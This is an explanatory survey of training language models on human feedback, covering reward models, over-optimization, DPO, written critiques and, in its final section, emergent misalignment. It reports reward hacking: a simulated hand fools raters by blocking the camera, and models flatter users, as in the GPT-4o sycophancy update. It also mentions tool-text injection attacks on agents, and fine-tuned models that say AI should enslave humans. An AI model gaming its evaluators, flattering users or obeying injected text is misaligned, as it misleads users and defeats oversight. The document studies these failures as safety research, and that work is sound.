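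Even if the reported numbers are accurate, HOST fails more than a third of the time on new tasks. A person can't check the whole motion in advance, as they can with MT3, but a program could compare HOST's predicted images with what the cameras show after each set of movements and stop the robot if the two differ. Chen and colleagues report no test of this, and the robot could make up to 32 movements before the program detected a mismatch.

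## Teaching a simulated robot a backflip by comparing video clips

Few people could demonstrate a backflip by steering a one-legged robot through it, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, land upright and repeat. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

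The alternative was to write a reward function by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes one that combines backward rotation with height and other measurements. The researchers spent two hours writing it, and it produced a less elegant backflip than training through comparisons did.

### From choices to rewards

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the robot acts in the simulator, randomly to begin with, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a neural network called the reward model. In the second, the program shows a person pairs of clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or skips the pair if it is impossible to judge. The third process trains the reward model on all the choices so far.

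The person never gives a score, so the reward model has to infer rewards from choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into ratings:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the total predicted reward over clip A, and R_B is the same for clip B. If the totals are equal, the person has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's total is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change it. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

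Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

loss = −Σ ln P(the clip the person chose)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance. If the person chooses A, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss, and if the person chooses B, it adds 1.31. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that the model wouldn't overreact to a slip.

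The 900 choices contain at most about 900 bits of information, which is very little for learning to control a robot, but they only had to convey the goal. The robot learned how to achieve it through about 70 hours of simulated practice. Each choice compared two 1.5-second clips, so the person watched about 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the practice time.

### Which clips to ask about

Some comparisons are more informative than others. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the choices. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being chosen, the person's answer will correct at least one of them, but if all three give it 90%, the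 answer will probably add little.

On some tasks, however, this selection worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement also failed to beat random selection for language models. On the robot tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

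### Comparison with the true reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. As an ideal rater, they used a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Human choices were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. With 1,400 of the program's choices, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

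Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so human time was no longer the main obstacle.

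The robot results with human raters come from a single run per task. The researchers also made the choices themselves for the backflip and for two of the eight robot tasks, so the backflip result doesn't show how well a beginner would have taught the robot.

### The hand in front of the camera

A reward model can fail when the policy reaches situations that the model's training data didn't cover, a form of distribution shift. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model can overestimate the reward where it has no feedback. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevents this, because a person sees the strange behaviour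 and can reject it.

A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera, so that on video it only appeared to hold the object. The raters judged by the video and rewarded this. The reward model had learned their preference correctly, so more comparisons by the same people from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was easy once someone had noticed the trick. A rater reading a long medical or legal answer may have no comparable way to see that something in it only looks right.

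### How quality rises and then falls

Training against an imperfect reward model can raise the scores that model gives while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a language model against each of these and scored the results with the gold model.

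The gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a larger b makes it start to decline at a smaller d. The table shows an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

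| Distance d | Improvement in real quality |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10.0 | −1.51 |

A simpler way to use a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found R = d(a − bd), with different constants. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

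Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. Hopper needed only 900 comparisons, presumably because recognizing one movement is much easier than judging answers to all kinds of requests.

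The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh comparisons would help. If developers divide the training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each, the improvement becomes d(a − b ln(d/k)). In the invented case, four rounds would raise the improvement at d = 5 from 0.98 to 4.44. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Their experiment also left out mistakes by human raters, because the gold model's judgement was correct by definition, so it could not have revealed a trick like the simulated hand's.

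### From backflips to chatbots

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 other prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

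The reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. Processing each prompt's comparisons as a group solved this. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

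Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the best possible policy under a penalty of strength β:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, π_ref is the model before this training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

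Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. This leaves a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The person chose y_w over y_l, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. For answers of 100 tokens, that is an average change of about 10% per token.

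Direct preference optimization is much simpler than reinforcement learning, because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't generate new answers during training. One experiment used 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a person's choice between them. In another, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. But removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits this method and similar ones.

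### When people prefer flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

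Experiments confirm that people tend to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also rated these answers higher for quality, so training on such ratings would encourage the flattery that misled them.

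*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In the paper's model, optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s·r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the optimization strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn 1 point more than corrections. After optimization with s = 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and with s = 3, 83%.

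They also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased flattery on these questions and reduced it on the others.

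Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common, which would be 1 point in the example. They haven't tested this correction in training. It requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model under strong optimization might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

### When raters disagree

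InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. People are also inconsistent with themselves: in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could be from about 57% to 79%.

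Excluding a few careless raters wouldn't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes inconsistency as a matter of degree, with no separate group of bad raters. Raters also sometimes disagree without anyone being mistaken. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) explains that a question may be ambiguous, or people may want different things.

The usual Bradley–Terry training can't distinguish these cases because, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out, it treats differing choices as noisy estimates of one true preference. If 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, the same as if everyone chose short answers 60% of the time. Strong optimization would then give nearly everyone short answers, including the people who always prefer detailed ones. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*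 (2025), mixing opposite preferences also led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

### What the remedies can fix

Ensembles can catch some errors, because reward models that agree on their training data may score unfamiliar answers very differently. Developers can average the scores or reduce the reward where the models disagree, so that an answer gains less from one model's mistake. But *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial, and *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often require more computation to train or use. Ensembles also can't correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same raters. Three reward models trained on the choices of people fooled by the simulated hand would probably all reward the trick.

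New comparisons help correct the errors that appear when a policy moves beyond its original data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends them as a more efficient use of a limited budget than a fixed dataset. They would not remove raters' preference for flattery, since the new raters may share it. Written feedback can explain what is wrong with an answer, but only if the person giving it notices the problem.

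Developers therefore need tests that don't depend on whether people like an answer, such as checking whether a model corrects a false statement when the user seems to believe it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

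## Training language models on written critiques

A choice between two answers records which one a person prefers, but not why. A critique such as "The summary leaves out that she had already paid the rent" points to the mistake and nearly supplies the correction. But training algorithms can't use a critique directly, so most methods first convert it into a score or a corrected answer for the model to imitate, for example.

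### Marking good and bad moves

Learning from human critique predates large language models. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), a teacher demonstrated a task to a robot and then marked good and bad stretches of the robot's own attempts. With these marks, the learner came to outperform its teacher. But the marks only showed where a mistake was, not what the right action would have been. *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009) therefore also let the teacher correct the motion by a certain amount. In tests on a Segway robot, corrections worked at least as well as extra demonstrations.

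Ordinary users can give this kind of feedback too. In 2010, Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, had ten people teach a program to command five soldiers in the strategy game Wargus. The battles were too fast for the users to demonstrate good play, but they could pause a battle, scroll back and mark any possible action as good or bad. The program then practised on its own, using both the game's reward and a loss for each marked situation:

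loss = −ln(1 + P(good) − P(bad))

P(good) is the total probability that the policy gives the actions marked good, and P(bad) is the same for those marked bad. Unmarked actions don't appear in the formula, because a user who marks one good move may not mark the others.

The table shows results with marks from the best and the worst teacher on each of two maps. Each score is the winning side's remaining health, negative if the program lost.

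| Map | Marks | Score without practice | Score with 100 practice battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −230.9 | −79.2 |
| 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| 1 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
| 2 | None | −210.9 | −33.7 |
| 2 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

Without marks, the program reached only −7.4 on the first map and 12.1 on the second, even after 500 practice battles. On the first map, one user's 33 marks helped more than another's 115, so the quality of the marks matters at least as much as their number.

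Practice was less helpful with the users present. Nine of the ten users reached a score of 50 when the program learned from marks alone, but only six did when it also practised. The users had to wait several minutes for each practice session, and most gave only about half as many marks. Sometimes the program played worse after practice and seemed to ignore their advice, which frustrated them.

### One hundred comments on summaries

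Large language models made it possible to give feedback in ordinary sentences. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used such feedback to improve summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT summarized 100 posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then received each post with its summary and comment, and wrote 20 revisions of each summary.

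A program compared the embedding of each revision with that of the comment and kept the most similar revision. This works if the comment describes what a good summary would contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions. The training inputs were only the posts, so GPT-3 learned to write the improved kind of summary without needing a comment.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, compared with 19% for the original GPT-3. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on InstructGPT's first summaries, which involved no comments, raised the figure to 44%, so most of the gain came from imitating a better model. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the version trained on revisions to the one trained on first summaries 57% of the time, but the standard error was five points, so the difference could be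 due to chance.

There is better evidence that the comments improved the revisions themselves. The chosen revisions incorporated points from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised its summary without seeing the comment. Evaluators also preferred the chosen revisions to the first summaries 67% of the time.

The method requires a model that can follow a comment, which small models of the time could rarely do. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest, with 175 billion weights, succeeded 38.5% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion weights succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the smaller ones about 1%.

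### The same method with 5,000 comments

A year later, the team repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 comments from hired annotators. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the advantage from 100 comments did not reappear. The model trained on 100 revisions and the comparison model both had a win rate of 19.6% against human summaries. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 51%, because the human summaries were now much better. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time.

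Choosing revisions by their similarity to the comment also stopped working. The chosen revision beat a random one only 48% of the time. The researchers had written the first 100 comments themselves, whereas the new ones came from many people and varied much more. Asking a language model whether each revision followed the comment worked better, with a win rate of 56%. Picking the longest revision won 65% of the time, so evaluators may have been rewarding length itself, or longer revisions may have covered more of the post.

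The method improved as the number of comments grew, and it matched or beat fine-tuning on summaries the annotators had written. The best results came from combining comments with comparisons. The model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the annotators' choices picked one. Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to the human summary 50.8% of the time. Collecting the data and running the evaluations cost $40,000.

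### Critiques that rescue failed attempts

Revisions can also help reinforcement learning when a problem is too hard for the model. Under GRPO, the algorithm used to train models on a single mathematics problem, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the model all its failed answers together with critiques of them and let it try again. If a revision succeeds, it replaces one of the failures.

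If all eight answers to a problem fail and a successful revision replaces one of them, the mean reward rises from 0 to 0.125. The version of GRPO used here doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. Training can then make the successful answer more likely.

On open-ended tasks such as general chat, the method matched the final performance of training on scores alone in fewer than half as many steps. Llama-3.1-8B's average over several benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for a method that used critiques but didn't show the model its other failed attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods differed by only about two points. The method saves training steps, but a much larger language model critiqued every answer, and using people instead would still require an enormous number of critiques.

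### A grader that learns from an expert

A model may have to write 100,000 short stories during training, more than an expert can read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) have an expert critique a small share of the model's answers, then use those critiques to teach a grader that scores the rest. The grader is a reward model, so training against it for too long leads to over-optimization. They therefore alternate between training the model and updating the grader with new critiques of the model's latest answers.

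The experiments used two tasks that have no single right answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read AI safety research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each. In both cases, the grader started as a copy of the model in training. A larger Claude model played the expert, writing a detailed critique of an answer and then scoring the answer from 0 to 100.

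Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

S₀ is the average score the expert gave the model before training, and S is the average after training with the method. S_max is the average after training directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points for stories and six for plans. Direct training eventually made the answers repetitive, and Ye and Benton decided by hand where to stop it, so S_max depends partly on their judgement.

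The table shows their main results. An expert sample is one answer that the expert has critiqued and scored. The savings are relative to direct training.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques turned into a rubric in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
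| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Critiques in the grader's prompt

Teaching the grader through its prompt takes the fewest resources. The expert model compared ten of its own critiques with the grader's attempts to critique the same answers, then wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 such rubrics, tested them against the expert's scores on 800 stories, and combined the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert assessed 100 new stories, and if quality had begun to fall, Ye and Benton made new rubrics from fresh critiques.

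This approach used about 3,000 expert samples, mostly to choose rubrics and check quality. Testing the rubrics took far more examples than writing them, as expected from learning theory.

Stories improved mainly in the first round, and later rubrics added little. For research plans, the rubrics were no better than the original grader, which recovered 39% of the gap without any critiques. Training with the original grader still required expert samples to decide when to stop. Haiku 4.5 may already have learned most of what a rubric could add. Putting five complete critiques in the prompt instead of a rubric helped neither model much.

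### Why a grader stops being useful

Training depends on whether the grader ranks answers to the same prompt the way the expert would. Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40 points, and the grader gives them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The expert's scores differ from their average by +15, +5, −5 and −15, and the grader's by +15, −5, +5 and −15. The products of these paired differences average 100, and dividing by 125, the variance of each set of scores, gives a correlation of 0.8. The grader reverses the order of the second and third stories, but training on its scores should still improve the model.

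After further training, the model may have learned to write the ornate sentences that the grader scores highly. The expert gives four new stories the same scores as before, but the grader now gives them 90, 80, 85 and 95, raising its average from 65 to 87.5. The average product is −25 and the correlation is −0.4, so more training would make the stories worse.

In the experiments, the correlation did fall during training, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. But even while the correlation was positive, quality sometimes dropped suddenly because the model's answers became incoherent or much too long. A calculation based on small changes can't predict these drops. Measuring the correlation reliably took around 1,000 expert samples.

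### Fine-tuning on fresh critiques

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than changing its prompt. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed a new batch of answers from the current model, and the grader trained on those assessments too. The version for stories that used the least expert data started with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 at each update.

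Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of samples made its scores agree less with the expert's. The scores became more accurate only after the model had trained on more samples. So although this method is more efficient than direct training, it isn't few-shot learning in the usual sense.

The written critiques seem to be essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as many samples as the most expensive version with critiques. But a grader could learn without the scores. Ye and Benton put the expert's critique in the grader's prompt, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce such assessments without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on complete assessments with the same number of samples.

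However, the scores-only grader also differed in producing a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first. Some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring and not from the content of the expert's critiques. Testing a grader that reasons freely but learns only from scores would separate the two effects.

Another experiment confirmed the value of fresh critiques. The researchers retrained the original Qwen3-8B with graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the grader from the first round did not, because it was trained only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, which lacked the flaws that appear later.

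### The cost with a human expert

The expert in all these experiments was a language model. Its scores varied by four or five points when it graded the same story repeatedly, but a group of human experts would probably disagree more and might write shorter critiques. The measure treats the expert's judgement as correct, so it can't detect training that exploits the expert's weaknesses.

Critiquing 3,000 samples is still a lot of work for a person. If each story takes 15 minutes to read and critique, the job takes 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work. That may be feasible for a company with several experts, but not for one specialist with a few afternoons. Attempts to choose more informative answers for the expert to critique did no better than choosing at random.

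Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, each with one model, and ran each method once or twice. They consider the differences between methods large compared with the variation between runs, but the exact percentages could change. The larger of the two gaps between methods remained with Haiku 4.5, which is encouraging. Fine-tuning recovered everything, while prompting recovered about a third.

### Models that repeat the same mistake

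Users also give critiques during a conversation, when the model has to respond immediately, without any change to its weights. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5 respond to such critiques. A model tried to solve a hard problem. If it failed, a second model that had the solution gave a hint without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again.

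All the models, which date from 2025, left many problems unsolved after several hints. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong solution to a differential equation. The teacher pointed out the false assumption behind the solution, but the model defended and repeated its answer. After a more detailed hint, it gave the same answer without any reasoning.

Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such conversations about mathematics, giving it a reward of 1 if it eventually reached the right answer. The teacher doesn't have to be a better model, because a copy of the student can give useful hints if it has the solution. In a check, the teacher revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases.

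On a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained Flash model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also made better use of hints in subjects it hadn't trained on. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts. Extra attempts alone can raise this percentage, but all three versions had the same number.

| Task | Original model | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
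|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

About two thirds of the average gain comes from the language puzzles, so the skill transfers unevenly. On ten other tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and solving mazes, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, but the model got worse at two, including editing code.

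In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Cook, Antognini and colleagues found similar benefits for a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. It trained on conversations with up to four attempts but kept improving over ten attempts in tests. Training also helped when a user revealed a problem piece by piece. The original model solved 92.0% of mathematics problems given all at once and 62.7% of those given in pieces. Training on conversations raised the second figure to 69.9%, while training on single answers raised it only to 63.7%.

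A model that receives half a problem should ask for the rest, but training rewarded only the final answer, which did little to encourage questions. Cook and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on conversations in which useful questions replaced some of its wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification.

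### When the critique is wrong

The teachers in these conversations had the right answer or the results of a test program. Following their advice therefore nearly always helped, and a model could learn to agree with any correction. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage flattery for this reason. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, describes the same risk for models trained on critiques and revised answers.

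Following every correction can help or hurt, depending on both the user and the model. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. If the model changes its answer after every objection, and each justified objection leads to the right answer, it gains 15 correct answers and loses 10, ending with 85. Now suppose a better model answers 95 questions correctly and the user objects at the same rates. It gains about 4 correct answers and loses about 12, ending with about 87, when it would have kept all 95 by ignoring the user.

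The break-even accuracy in this example is about 86%. As models improve, they therefore need to be more selective about whose corrections they accept. One possible remedy is to train them with teachers who are sometimes wrong. The reward would still depend on reaching the right answer, so the model would have to check each hint instead of trusting it. The experiments in the two Google DeepMind papers used only helpful teachers, so they don't show whether this would work.

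A model's own critiques can't replace reliable outside feedback. When Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict the teacher's hints, it could critique and correct its own answers, and did even better than with an informed teacher. But Tayal and colleagues point out that self-critique can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and often fails when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

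Some wrong feedback is deliberate. An AI agent treats error messages and search results as feedback on its actions, so anyone who controls that text can try to steer the agent. Tayal and colleagues cite an attack that used a tool's text and succeeded against GPT-4o 96.7% of the time. They recommend tracking where feedback comes from so that a system can give more weight to trustworthy sources.

### Learning only from the useful parts

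Wrong or irrelevant feedback does more damage if it changes the model's weights, because it then affects later conversations. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a method, SLIFT, that sorts each message before the model learns from it. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of a scientific idea and then replies: "That date is wrong, a kitchen analogy would help, and please write me a poem about autumn." The date is a required fix, because every good answer to the original request must get it right. The analogy is an optional refinement, because a good answer could do without it. The poem is a new request with no bearing on the first answer.

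SLIFT adds two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model. The first set learns the required fixes by self-distillation, with the user's correction in the teacher's prompt instead of a demonstration. A second loss term keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original. The second set learns from the optional refinements. Given a request and a draft answer, it either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change, so that one user's preference for, say, kitchen analogies doesn't affect every later explanation.

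Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with other ways of learning from past conversations. The table shows average scores on new requests from MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Looking up past conversations by keyword | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| A-Mem, a store of linked notes | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
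| Direct preference optimization | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, required fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, fixes and refinements | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Most of the other methods did slightly worse than not learning. Sorting the feedback helped both models, and so did keeping refinements separate from fixes. When Ministral learned both in the same way, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Without examples in which the draft needed no change, a model trained on real users' messages fell from 69.7% to 57.6% accuracy on an instruction-following test, probably because it kept altering answers that were already right.

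A language model rated 97% of the feedback from simulated users as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with about 50% of the feedback from real conversations. After training on real feedback, Ministral improved by 3.8 points at following instructions, but by only about one point on new requests from the same collection of conversations. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a deployed model would learn.

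Sorting also doesn't verify that a correction is true. SLIFT uses the original model to judge whether a good answer must include the correction, so it can reject a false claim only if that model can identify it as false. If a user confidently gives the wrong date for an obscure event, SLIFT could treat that date as a required fix and teach it to the model that serves other users.

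## Small sets of bad examples that change a whole model

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving people or encouraging harm. One mislabelled picture can also reverse an image classifier's answer, and one false correction can teach a language model a wrong date, but in those cases the damage stays close to the bad example.

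### Six thousand insecure programs

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant gives an answer that contains a security flaw and doesn't mention it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. In one example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model was asked for three philosophical thoughts and wrote that AI should enslave humans and rule the world.

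Most answers were still normal. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for producing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, because picking questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate.

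*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. In the first, models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so ordinary side effects of fine-tuning, such as catastrophic forgetting, can't explain the result. In the second, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. These models also behaved normally. Betley and colleagues suggested that an honest assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but would not secretly give it to someone who wanted a working program.

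Later work found misalignment in the second control under some conditions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1% when they put the test questions in a similar classroom context. With GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

### Why a general character is easier to learn

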